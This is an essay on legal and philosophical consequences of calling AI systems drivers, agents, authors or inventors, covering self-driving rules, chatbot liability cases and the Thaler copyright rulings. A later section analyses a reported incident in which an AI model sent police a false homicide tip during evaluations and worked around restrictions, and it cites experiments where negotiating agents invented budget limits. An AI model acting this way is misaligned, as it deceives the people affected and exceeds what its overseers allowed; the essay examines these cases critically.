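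Some roles seem to involve the mind. Suppose a court has used an AI system as its interpreter for several years. The system asks witnesses to repeat answers it did not catch, and it warns the judge when a word has two meanings. A sceptic might say that understanding is just a trait human interpreters happen to share, rather than something the role requires, so filling the role gives us no reason to think the system understands anything.

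A functionalist about the mind would disagree. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. Spaak reports that Moore treats intention as a functional kind in this sense. On this view, two very different organisms could both be in pain if something in each played the same causal role. If understanding is also a functional kind, then a system understands if something in it does everything that understanding does, just as anything made to tell the time is a clock. The inference test would then be wrong to set understanding aside as a merely human trait.

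This objection is serious because the test itself assumes that different things can do the same job. The objection is also partly correct. If understanding is a capacity and the system's work in court measures it, then filling the role is evidence that the system understands. The test does not permanently reserve any trait for humans.

But interpreting requires much less than understanding does. Someone who understands the sentence "the brakes failed" expects that the car didn't stop, can suggest what might have prevented it, and would be surprised to hear that the driver then parked normally. An interpreter can translate the sentence correctly without any of this. A phrasebook that happened to contain every sentence spoken at the trial could be used to produce a perfect transcript, but few functionalists would say that it understood the case, because nothing inside it plays the part that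 understanding plays in a person.

So a functionalist also needs evidence from outside the courtroom. Many current AI systems provide plenty, since they can answer questions about a text they have translated and draw conclusions from it. These abilities are much better evidence of understanding than the title of interpreter, and their value as evidence doesn't depend on the court having given the system that title.

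Philosophers disagree about whether functionalism is true, and one could accept it for intention while doubting it for pain. Novelli and colleagues argue that people can predict and explain the behaviour of complex AI systems only by treating them as if they had beliefs and goals, an approach called the intentional stance. They add that one can reasonably doubt whether this is enough for legal personality, if that depends on dignity or conscience. A functionalist could take the success of such predictions as a sign that the systems really have goals, while a sceptic could call talk of goals a convenient way of speaking.

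The other dispute is about the roles themselves. The legal philosopher Leslie Green argues that law is distinguished less by what it does than by how it does it, namely by making and applying rules. Mihal replies that swimming pools and private clubs also run on rules, and nobody regards theirs as law. Whoever is right about law, Green's idea fits some human roles quite well. A machine with a good enough record could serve as a juror if the job is to reach accurate verdicts, but not if the job is to let the accused be judged by fellow citizens, whatever its abilities. A functionalist and a sceptic could therefore agree completely about the machine's mind and still disagree about whether it should sit on the jury.

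## What follows when software counts as the driver?

In its 2015 letter to NHTSA, Google suggested three ways to read "driver" for a car without a steering wheel. The word could be meaningless, so rules mentioning a driver would not apply. It could refer to the self-driving system. Or the "driver's position" could be the front left seat, even if the person there could not steer. Google wanted different readings for different rules. NHTSA chose the self-driving system for most of them, because the system would do the driving.

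Google argued that passengers with pedals or switches could make the car less safe by overriding the system. The new reading of "driver" helped Google less than the headlines suggested. Carmakers in the United States certify their own cars to federal standards, and NHTSA checks the cars with set tests. Google therefore needed standards its car could meet as worded, and NHTSA needed tests it could run on a car driven by software.

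### Hands, feet and eyes

The federal brake standard required a foot control. NHTSA accepted that the software was the driver, noted that it had "neither feet nor hands", and concluded that the car would not comply with the standard as written, however well it braked. The lighting standard raised the same problem because it required a headlamp switch worked by a movement of "the driver's hand or foot". Since treating the software as the driver did not change these requirements, Google would have to ask for an exemption or wait for the agency to rewrite the standards.

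Software could satisfy the wording of some other rules, but NHTSA had no way to test whether it did. Warning lights had to be visible to the driver, for example, and mirrors had to show the driver a certain stretch of road. The agency agreed that the system could receive this information electronically. But its mirror test started from the position of the driver's eyes, and the software had no eyes.

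Other rules protected the driver's body. One required a seat for the driver, and NHTSA agreed that software didn't need one. Another required a seat-belt warning at the driver's seat. Software doesn't need the warning, but the person who now sits there does. NHTSA would not accept that Google could drop it, and suggested a warning for every occupied seat. The old rule protected this person only as the driver, so she could have lost the protection when a computer became the driver, although a crash would hurt her just as much.

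NHTSA treated the computer as the driver, but in the same letter it let Google keep treating the left side of the car, where human drivers customarily sit, as the "driver side". Each rule uses "driver" for its own purpose, which is reasonable but makes "the computer is the driver" a poor summary of the letter.

Google's project head, Chris Urmson, had told NHTSA that automated systems react faster than human drivers and don't get distracted. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) quotes the transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, replying that "the burden remains on self-driving car manufacturers" to prove that their cars meet the standards. NHTSA's letter supports the conclusion that the software, not a passenger, must be able to work the controls. It isn't evidence that the software reacts quickly, because NHTSA had not tested the software.

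### Who answers for a traffic violation

NHTSA's standards concern how companies build cars, while the states write most of the rules of the road. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* (2017) treated the owner of a self-driving system as the car's operator, "solely" for the purposes of traffic law and whether or not the owner was in the car. It also treated the system itself as licensed. Both were fictions, since a company in Dallas isn't operating a car in Houston in any ordinary sense, and no examiner had tested the software.

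In Texas, *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) moved the title of operator from the owner to the software. An engaged system now "is the operator of the vehicle", and neither it nor anyone else needs a driving licence. Police must issue any ticket to the vehicle's owner or, for a commercial driverless service, to the company that holds the state's authorisation. The tickets go to much the same people as before, so someone who heard only about the change of title might wrongly think that the owner had escaped responsibility.

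The older rule had a stated limit, as Lord Mansfield's fiction about Minorca did. The newer one makes the system the operator for purposes "including" traffic law, which leaves open what else it covers. After a crash, a victim who sued the operator could therefore be suing software that owns nothing, although Texas does require the vehicle to carry liability insurance. A separate proposal, Hopper's *Texas House Bill HB5117* (2025), would have made the system's manufacturer the operator "solely" for deciding liability in a collision, so a car could have had one operator for traffic law and another for a lawsuit.

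The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does almost the reverse. It never treats software as the driver. While a car is driving itself, a person who is in a position to take control of it but isn't controlling it is the "user-in-charge", and the law takes her to be "the driver of, and driving, the vehicle".

Parliament limited this fiction. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, and courts may not treat her as having caused something that the car did. But she keeps a driver's other duties, such as staying sober, and she loses her protection if the car asks her to take over and she hasn't done so by the end of a set period.

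A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives. It must have a good reputation and sound finances. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can order the company to prevent a repeat, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. Officials decide whether there was an infraction by asking whether a person in control of the car would have committed an offence, assuming that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of that person. They can therefore find that a car committed an infraction by running a red light without deciding whether it noticed the light.

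Criminal punishment in Britain falls on companies and people. Giving the government false safety information, or withholding safety information, can bring up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if someone then dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident the information would have warned about. Managers who consent to a company's offence commit it too. Crash victims claim from an insurer under an earlier Act, passed in 2018, according to the law firm Shoosmiths. Most of this has yet to take effect. The government is aiming for full implementation in 2027, according to Carrilho, writing for Net Zero Compare.

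California's rule on violations, *Vehicle Code section 38752*, does not depend on identifying a driver. The police notice records what the car allegedly did, where and when, and its number plate. The section sets no fine, and a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, so Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (2026) is misleading when it describes the notices as "mirroring the consequences faced by human drivers".

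A DMV spokesman said in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* that the manufacturer gets the notice because it is "responsible for correcting the behavior". A fine is meant to make a human driver more careful, but software will make the same turn again until an engineer changes it. The stronger penalty is to restrict the business. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists powers to limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive.

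| | Driver or operator in law | Who answers for a traffic violation | Who can commit a crime under these rules | Who pays after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, since 2025 | The software | The owner or authorisation holder, by ticket | Anyone running a commercial driverless service without authorisation | The vehicle must carry liability insurance |
| UK, when in force | The user-in-charge, if there is one | The authorised company, by order or penalty | Companies, staff and managers who falsify or hide safety information | An insurer, in the first instance |
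| California's notice rule | Nobody named | The manufacturer, by notice and possible limits on its permit | No new crime | Not covered |

None of the rules in the table penalizes the software itself. They call it different things, and a reader could not tell from the names who would be punished.

### A duty of care for a "computer driver"

*Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), by the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, proposes that legislators recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If it drove in a way that would be negligent in a person, its manufacturer would have to pay. Someone hurt by a human driver can sue for negligence, and has to show that the driver was less careful than a reasonable driver would have been. Without such a law, someone hurt by a self-driving car may instead have to show that the product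 was defective, which can mean paying experts to examine its design.

The proposal uses "negligent" only in the courts' sense, which doesn't require the software to care about anyone. The rule "manufacturers must pay when their systems drive worse than a reasonable person would" has the same effect without calling the software a driver. A good reason for this rule is that a pedestrian's claim shouldn't be harder to prove just because no human was at the wheel.

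A human driver with a spotless record still has to pay after running a red light, so a manufacturer shouldn't escape paying for one unusual mistake because its cars crash less often than people do. The standard of a reasonable human driver might also be too lenient for software that can react in half the time a person needs. A court could instead ask what a reasonable computer driver would have done, but judges and jurors have no everyday experience of being one, so they would need expert testimony again.

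The phrase could do harm if it led jurors to blame the computer instead of the company. The experiments on blame discussed later are relevant to this question.

### A good record and a freeway ban

None of these legal labels is much evidence that the software drives well. In Texas, the applicant or the manufacturer states in writing that each vehicle can obey traffic law, and the motor vehicle department must approve the application if the paperwork meets the rules. Approval therefore rests on a claim of ability, though officials can step in later if a vehicle proves dangerous. California goes further, requiring makers of ordinary-sized cars to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and to set out a structured argument that the car is safe. In Britain, ministers will judge whether a car can drive safely and legally in particular places and conditions,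 with "careful and competent human drivers" as the benchmark.

Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's own figure. Over about 270 million miles, Waymo counted 841 fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers. This implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

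An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found a large advantage for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered roughly 50 million miles. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that the advantage varied by city.

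This record did not prevent California's freeway ban. Kelety reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November 2026. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), another car appeared to try to get past a highway patrol "traffic break", in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. Similar incursions in May had already led to restrictions and corrections, and California imposed the ban because they happened again. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

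The record and the ban are compatible, because an average over all miles reveals little about rare situations. Suppose, using invented figures, that one mile in 10,000 passed a construction zone (27,000 miles in all) and that Waymo's cars were 50 times as likely as human drivers to injure someone there. Since humans have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, this would produce about five crashes, which would be hard to notice among the 185. Road workers would still be right to object. The DMV's stated concern was the presence of workers and equipment in the closures, and it did not need to wait for someone to be hurt.

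Waymo calls its system the "Waymo Driver". It is hard to know how much this name, or the legal one, affected what people expected on Route 101, since a good safety record would also raise expectations. But some of what we expect from a driver at a closure comes from knowing that drivers are human. Like the lifeguard's examiners, a driving examiner can leave closed freeway lanes out of the test, because a human candidate can guess what people in orange vests are doing and wants to avoid hitting them. Someone who has never seen a traffic break will usually understand that the police car in front is there to hold her back. The third question of the inference test sets these abilities aside, and for software somebody has to test each one separately.

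The word "driver" also suggests the wrong number of drivers. Three Waymo cars that drive into a closure presumably share the same software, so their mistake is more like one driver making the same error three times. The same fault can occur in every car, so it is sensible to restrict the whole fleet, whereas if three people drove into a closure, it would be absurd to ban everyone who had learned at the same driving school. Shared software also means that a successful correction can reach every car.

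### Autopilot

Tesla's "Autopilot" is a product name with no legal role attached, and it overstated what the system could do. Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but a human has to watch the road the whole time. Defenders of the name can point out that pilots also stay in charge when an aircraft's autopilot is on, though most car buyers have never flown a plane and may not know this.

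In a survey that the IIHS published in 2019, researchers gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of several driver-assistance systems without saying who made them. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with at most 33% for any other name. About 6% thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot on, roughly twice the share for the other systems.

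The survey is fairly good evidence that names matter, because respondents were given only the names. Some had probably heard of Tesla's system, though, and were answering partly from its reputation. A later IIHS survey of people who owned such cars suggests other influences. Among Autopilot users, 42% were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, compared with 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise, a name that implies less automation. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, which may have influenced them more than the name did.

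In 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", a more advanced package. Both systems needed supervision, and Tesla had told customers that they must keep paying attention. The DMV replied that a disclaimer contradicting the name did not stop the name from being misleading. An administrative law judge agreed that Tesla's marketing was misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave the company time to change its marketing. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to sell cars in California, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla then sued to overturn the finding.

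Britain's 2024 Act makes it a criminal offence for a business to advertise in a way that is likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself safely and legally. Using the name "Autopilot" for a car that needs constant supervision could well break this law. Using "Waymo Driver" for an authorised car would not, because the car does drive itself.

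## What follows when software is called an agent?

Software companies now sell "agents" that book trips, answer customers and screen job applicants. The word causes more confusion than "driver" because it has three established meanings, and people can switch between them in an argument without making an obvious error.

In computing, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a rational agent picks the action it expects to do best on a performance measure. The measure can be almost anything, such as games of chess won or money saved on flights.

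In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. An agent can change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract in her name. The agent owes her loyalty and may not secretly take a commission from the other side.

In philosophy, an agent is a being that acts for reasons. Opening a window because the room is stuffy is an action in this sense, while tripping and falling through it is not. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) uses a stricter definition that includes forethought, intention and the ability to reflect on one's own conduct.

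A human estate agent is an agent in the computing, philosophical and legal senses, which may be why people rarely need to separate them. A thermostat is an agent only in the computing sense. A hiker alone on a mountain acts for reasons, as the philosophical sense requires, but not on anyone's behalf, as the legal sense requires. A shipping company that books cargo for an exporter is a legal agent, whether or not companies have reasons of their own.

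### From one meaning to another

Suppose a traveller tells a program to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora, a request Desai and Riedl use as an example. She reasons that it will choose the best hotel for her, because it is an agent and agents must put their principals' interests first. The program instead books a hotel that pays the developer a commission, although a better one next door costs less.

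Her first premise is true in the computing sense of "agent" and her second in the legal sense, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The replacement check used earlier on legal fictions turns her argument into "This program pursues goals, so it must put my interests first," which is unconvincing because the program's goal might be to earn the commission.

Loyalty is particularly unsafe to assume. Desai and Riedl argue that computer science's account of agents lacks the duty of loyalty and the rules on conflicts of interest. They want developers to include loyalty in value alignment, the training that gets a system to act as people want. If developers manage this, the traveller's conclusion could become true, but her evidence for it would be the training and the test results.

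The word "agent" can also lead someone to blame the program. They might argue that agents act for reasons and deserve blame for bad choices, so the program deserves blame for the hotel. A functionalist about the mind might defend this argument by saying that pursuing goals flexibly enough is acting for reasons. That could be right, but it needs an argument about how this program works, since a thermostat also pursues a goal.

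The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" because it can make decisions by itself. Margaryan answers that machines currently lack the features of an agent and are therefore tools. They disagree partly about what "agent" means, since software can make decisions without human input and still be unable to reflect on them. In some senses a program can be both a tool and an agent, because it can pursue goals while a company is legally answerable for it as a tool. Some experiments, discussed later, test whether calling software a "tool" or an "agent" changes whom people blame.

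### Why a program is not a legal agent

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, is an influential summary of American case law on agency. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting, explains what it means for software in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. She quotes its definition of agency as a "fiduciary relationship", meaning one that carries a duty of loyalty. The relationship arises when one person shows that she wants another to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents.

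Both parties to an agency relationship must be legal persons, so companies and governments qualify but computer programs don't. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter, calculator or fax machine that somebody uses to deal with other people.

Whether something can be a legal agent has little to do with intelligence. A child with "a minimum of physical and mental ability" can be one, and can even make a contract for an adult that would not bind the child personally. A program that outscored the child on every test would still not qualify, because it could not owe anybody anything. So the rule is not evidence that the program is as simple as a fax machine.

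The rule is fairly strict on people who use software. An employer can sometimes avoid paying for an accident if the employee was off on personal business, which lawyers call a "frolic". DeMott says that a malfunctioning program is not like that employee, and that its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty equipment, even if nobody anticipated the fault.

American e-commerce statutes use the term "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, applies it to a program that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without a human reviewing each one. A federal statute passed in 2000 uses the term in much the same way. Both exclude electronic agents from their definitions of a person, and the official commentary on the model law calls them tools of whoever uses them. The statutes allow a contract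 to be valid even if no human reviewed it, and they could have done so using the phrase "automatic system" instead.

The model law's drafters also wrote that programs might one day act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. Their description therefore depended partly on the technology of 1999. DeMott's reason applies however capable a program is, because a program that cannot hold rights or duties fails her test.

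### A chatbot and a hiring tool

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy.

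In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had to take reasonable care over what it told customers. Moffatt won about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

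Air Canada's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a legal agent. DeMott describes a 1917 decision against Thomas Edison's company, which had sent someone to hire singers for recitals. He promised them unconditional payment without the authority to do so. The court held the company to his promise because singers could reasonably believe that a person in his position had that authority. The airline had likewise put a chatbot in a position to answer customers' questions.

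The defence would have worked only if "agent" meant something that is liable for its own mistakes in place of the company. The word doesn't mean that in law, and its philosophical meaning doesn't support the defence either. An airline still has to pay when a human clerk carelessly misinforms a customer, even though the clerk may well deserve blame.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent was a company, Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. American laws against discrimination cover employers and their agents, so he sued Workday as an agent of the employers.

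In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this part of the case to go ahead. Employers had allegedly given Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting candidates, and she contrasted this with selling an employer a spreadsheet. The software's actions were important evidence of what the employers had delegated, but the agent would be Workday, which can consent, owe duties and pay damages. The phrase "an AI hiring tool can be an employer's agent" therefore misidentifies the agent. The ruling assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, so it is not evidence that the software discriminated.

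### Three proposals

The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argue in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law should change so that courts treat some programs as the legal agents of the people who operate them. If a program is merely a tool, they say, its operator may have to honour every deal it makes, however strange. Treating the program as an agent would let a court ask whether it had authority to make the deal and whether the customer could reasonably have believed it did. An airline whose program sold a $900 ticket for $9 could then refuse to honour the sale, because the buyer should have realised the price was a mistake.

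Chopra and White's theory doesn't require consciousness, because they take the intentional stance towards programs. They answer the objection that only persons can be agents by pointing to slaves in ancient Rome, who made contracts for their owners without being legal persons. The example shows that a legal system can have agents who are not legal persons, but it is weaker support for making software an agent, because the slaves were human beings who understood the deals they were making.

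The proposal has practical problems too. Courts can already refuse to enforce a contract when one side knew that the other had made an obvious mistake, so they could cancel the $9 ticket without calling the software an agent. A customer misled by a human who lacked authority can usually sue that human, but a program has no money to pay damages. For the same reason, the duty of loyalty would have no practical effect unless the developer or operator owed it.

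*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, starts from the view that AI programs have no intentions. Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew, so a company might escape liability by giving a job to software instead of a person. Ayres and Balkin therefore want courts to use objective standards, either presuming an intention from what the program did or asking whether its conduct was reasonable. The people and companies behind the program would be responsible for the harm.

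If a chatbot falsely says that a senator took bribes, American defamation law requires the senator to show that whoever made the statement knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. It may be impossible to show this about a program, or about engineers who never saw the sentence. Under an objective standard, the court could instead ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions against false accusations.

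The proposal doesn't depend on the claim that programs lack intentions, which is disputed and looks less certain as systems plan over longer periods. A court can judge precautions without knowing what, if anything, the program intended, just as it can find a human driver negligent without knowing what he was thinking. The more serious objection is that the defamation rule protects people who criticise officials and get something wrong, and a looser standard for chatbots might make companies block true criticism as well. Calling the chatbot an agent doesn't help decide how much protection its output should get.

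In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay argue that it is a mistake either to insist that software can't have intentions or to make it a legal person. They argue that legal intent has never simply described someone's inner state. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who signed a contract to sell his farm later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, by attributing employees' states of mind to the corporation.

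On this view, a court could treat a program's conduct as intentional for one purpose, such as an injury lawsuit, but not for another, such as a criminal trial. Responsibility would stay with the humans and companies behind the program. Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider how much initiative the system takes, whether it persists when it meets obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is.

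They also ran two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing components and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, it sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of AI agents negotiated software licences 100 times. The pairs always reached agreement, and they used tactics that nobody had suggested, including made-up budget limits. If a person made up a budget limit, a court would readily find that they meant to bluff.

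Gervais and Nay say that none of this establishes consciousness or moral agency. They also consider the objection that treating a program's conduct as intentional effectively makes the program a person. They reply that the attribution holds for one legal purpose at a time and leaves the program unable to sue, own property or claim rights. This is persuasive, because a court can decide that a company deceived a customer through its software without concluding that the software may sue the company.

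The experiments have another problem. Courts infer intent from a person's persistence because people who persist usually do intend the result. This inference relies on what humans are like, as did the one from holding a driving licence to caring about pedestrians. Gervais and Nay instead make persistence part of the test for intent. Lawmakers may define a legal term this way, but "intentional" then becomes a role word, and we can't infer from it what a program wants. This limit is easy to lose, even in their own article. In the abstract, they write that intention may no longer be exclusively human "as a matter of law", but they leave out those five words in the article's last sentence.

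### Laws against blaming the software

A California law, AB 316, directly addresses the kind of argument Air Canada made. Since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil suit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

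The statute bars the defence even if the defendant has excellent evidence that its system acted without human direction, so it is not a finding that AI systems lack autonomy. Legislators often exclude arguments that may be true. They presumably did so here because they thought a company that chooses to use an autonomous system shouldn't benefit from its autonomy when somebody gets hurt.

James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that state representative Adrielle Camuel wants to confirm that AI cannot count as a person or shield anyone from criminal liability. The second aim does not depend on the first, because a burglar who uses software to plan a break-in is guilty whatever the software's status, just as he would be if he had used a human accomplice.

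Cases are harder when nobody meant to commit a crime. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes the bill as aimed at people who use AI to commit crimes. That description does not obviously cover a company whose software does something illegal that no one there wanted. Gervais and Nay suggest asking whether the people who released the system knew they were taking an unjustifiable risk.

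### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description.

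Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records showed the tip marked as spam, so it never reached the police. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them in October.

Claude was clearly an agent in the computing sense. It found a form on an unfamiliar page, worked out what kind of text belonged there and sent it, which is good evidence that it can complete such tasks. The incident also shows that a system can achieve its assigned goal, here performing an example task, in a way that both its developer and the police would have wanted to prevent.

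Legally, Claude was Anthropic's tool. The law would have treated a temporary worker with the same instructions differently. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants. The instructions didn't mention tip forms, but no sensible worker would think that Anthropic wanted her to mislead murder detectives. She would have exceeded her authority, and the company could have argued that the tip was her own doing. On DeMott's account, the company can't make that argument about a program, though Chopra and White's proposal might allow it.

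In the philosophical sense of "agent", the question is whether Claude acted for reasons, and in particular whether it lied. A person who wrote that tip would be lying, because he would know he had seen nobody. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that you have none. Claude may have filled in the form with the sort of sentence tips usually contain, with no view about who would read it. Or it may have represented internally that the form was real and the statement false, and sent the tip anyway.

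The text of the tip fits both explanations. Researchers could look for better evidence by checking, for example, whether the model writes such tips when it has just read that detectives act on them, or whether its internal workings differ between invented claims and true ones. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation seems to fit the tip poorly, since the instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

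Responsibility can be judged without deciding whether the model lied. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the question would be whether it was reasonable to let a model act on random live pages without blocking forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the incidents' real-world impact as minimal, while the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring works, a precaution that makes sense in either case.

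## What follows when a machine is, or is not, named as author or inventor?

Courts have mostly refused to call machines authors or inventors, and people may then credit machines with too little, whereas they may credit software with too much when lawmakers call it a driver. In August 2022 a US appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor under American patent law. Mind Matters' *US Federal court rules* (2022) summed this up as "Machines do not 'invent' things", but the judges had not considered whether machines invent things, and nobody in the case disputed that this machine had.

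In the same article, the writer suggested that if the patent office had accepted the application, the press would have made the opposite mistake and announced that the office recognised an AI system as the equal of human inventors. Both headlines wrongly present a rule about who may hold a role as a finding about what a machine can do.

### Originating, owning and answering

A novelist normally writes her book, owns the copyright in it and is responsible for its contents. If she libels a neighbour in it, the neighbour can sue her, and if she copied a chapter from someone else, her reputation suffers. Because one person usually has all three roles, people rarely need to ask which one "author" refers to.

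One person can write a work while another owns it or answers for it. A ghostwriter writes a celebrity's memoir, but the celebrity may own it and has to defend it in interviews. Under the US Copyright Act, an employer is "considered the author" of what its staff write as part of their jobs. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a ruling on machine authors, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit gave the older example of married women in nineteenth-century America, who wrote books that qualified for copyright although coverture barred them from owning it.

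A court could refuse to call a machine an author because the machine can't originate anything, because it can't own anything, or because it can't be held responsible for anything. Only the first reason would imply that the machine can't create.

### A picture without an author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". When he applied to register the copyright in 2019, he named the machine as author and himself as owner, and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine". The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture.

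In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at seven features of how the rest of the Act treats authors and machines. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. After the author's death, a surviving spouse or children can exercise certain rights. Transferring a copyright takes a signature. Unpublished works are protected whatever the author's nationality or domicile. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that their owners may have repaired.

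Most of this list has nothing to do with the ability to create. A machine could write a great novel and still have no surviving spouse, nationality or property. The judges said that no single feature was necessary, since some authors have no children and married women once could not own their copyrights. They concluded that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human.

The judges explained the sixth feature, unlike the others, with a claim about what machines are like: "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." The opinion offers no evidence for this claim, and the result didn't depend on it, given the other six features. Elsewhere the judges acknowledged that people might one day build creative machines that respond to economic incentives, and they joked that Data, the android in *Star Trek*, might be worse than ChatGPT at writing poetry.

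They also quoted a commission that Congress set up in the 1970s, which called the computer an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. The quotation is good evidence of what "author" meant when Congress passed the Act in 1976, which is how they used it, but it is very poor evidence about the software of the 2020s.

Thaler also argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee, so he should be considered the author, as an employer would be. The court answered that the employer's rule passes on the authorship of something a human first created, and this work had no human author. Thaler called the machine an employee to get the copyright, and he could not point to anything else about employment, such as wages or a contract, that fitted their relationship.

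The judges did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires human authors. They also did not decide whether making and using the machine made Thaler the author, because he had given up that argument by insisting to the Copyright Office that the work lacked human authorship. They left open how much help from AI an author may have, but stressed that a person who uses AI can be the author of the result. The Copyright Office has sometimes refused such claims, as it did in 2023 with the AI-generated images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the case, welcomes the ruling but expects its practical effect to be "thin", because few people will insist, as Thaler did, that they contributed nothing.

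Thaler then went to the Supreme Court, where his lawyer, Ryan Abbott, asked in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether copyright can cover AI output that lacks a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a human. The justices declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). They left the D.C. Circuit's decision in place and did not answer Abbott's question, though Bomboy's title could suggest that they ruled on the claim.

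### The inventor called DABUS

Thaler also applied for patents around the world on a food container and an emergency light beacon, naming another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor. He said DABUS had invented both without human help.

The American decision, which Mind Matters reported, is the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that in American statutes this word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself". The judges said they did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention. Because the patent office had not challenged Thaler's account of how the inventions came about, the court decided the case on the assumption that DABUS had produced them.

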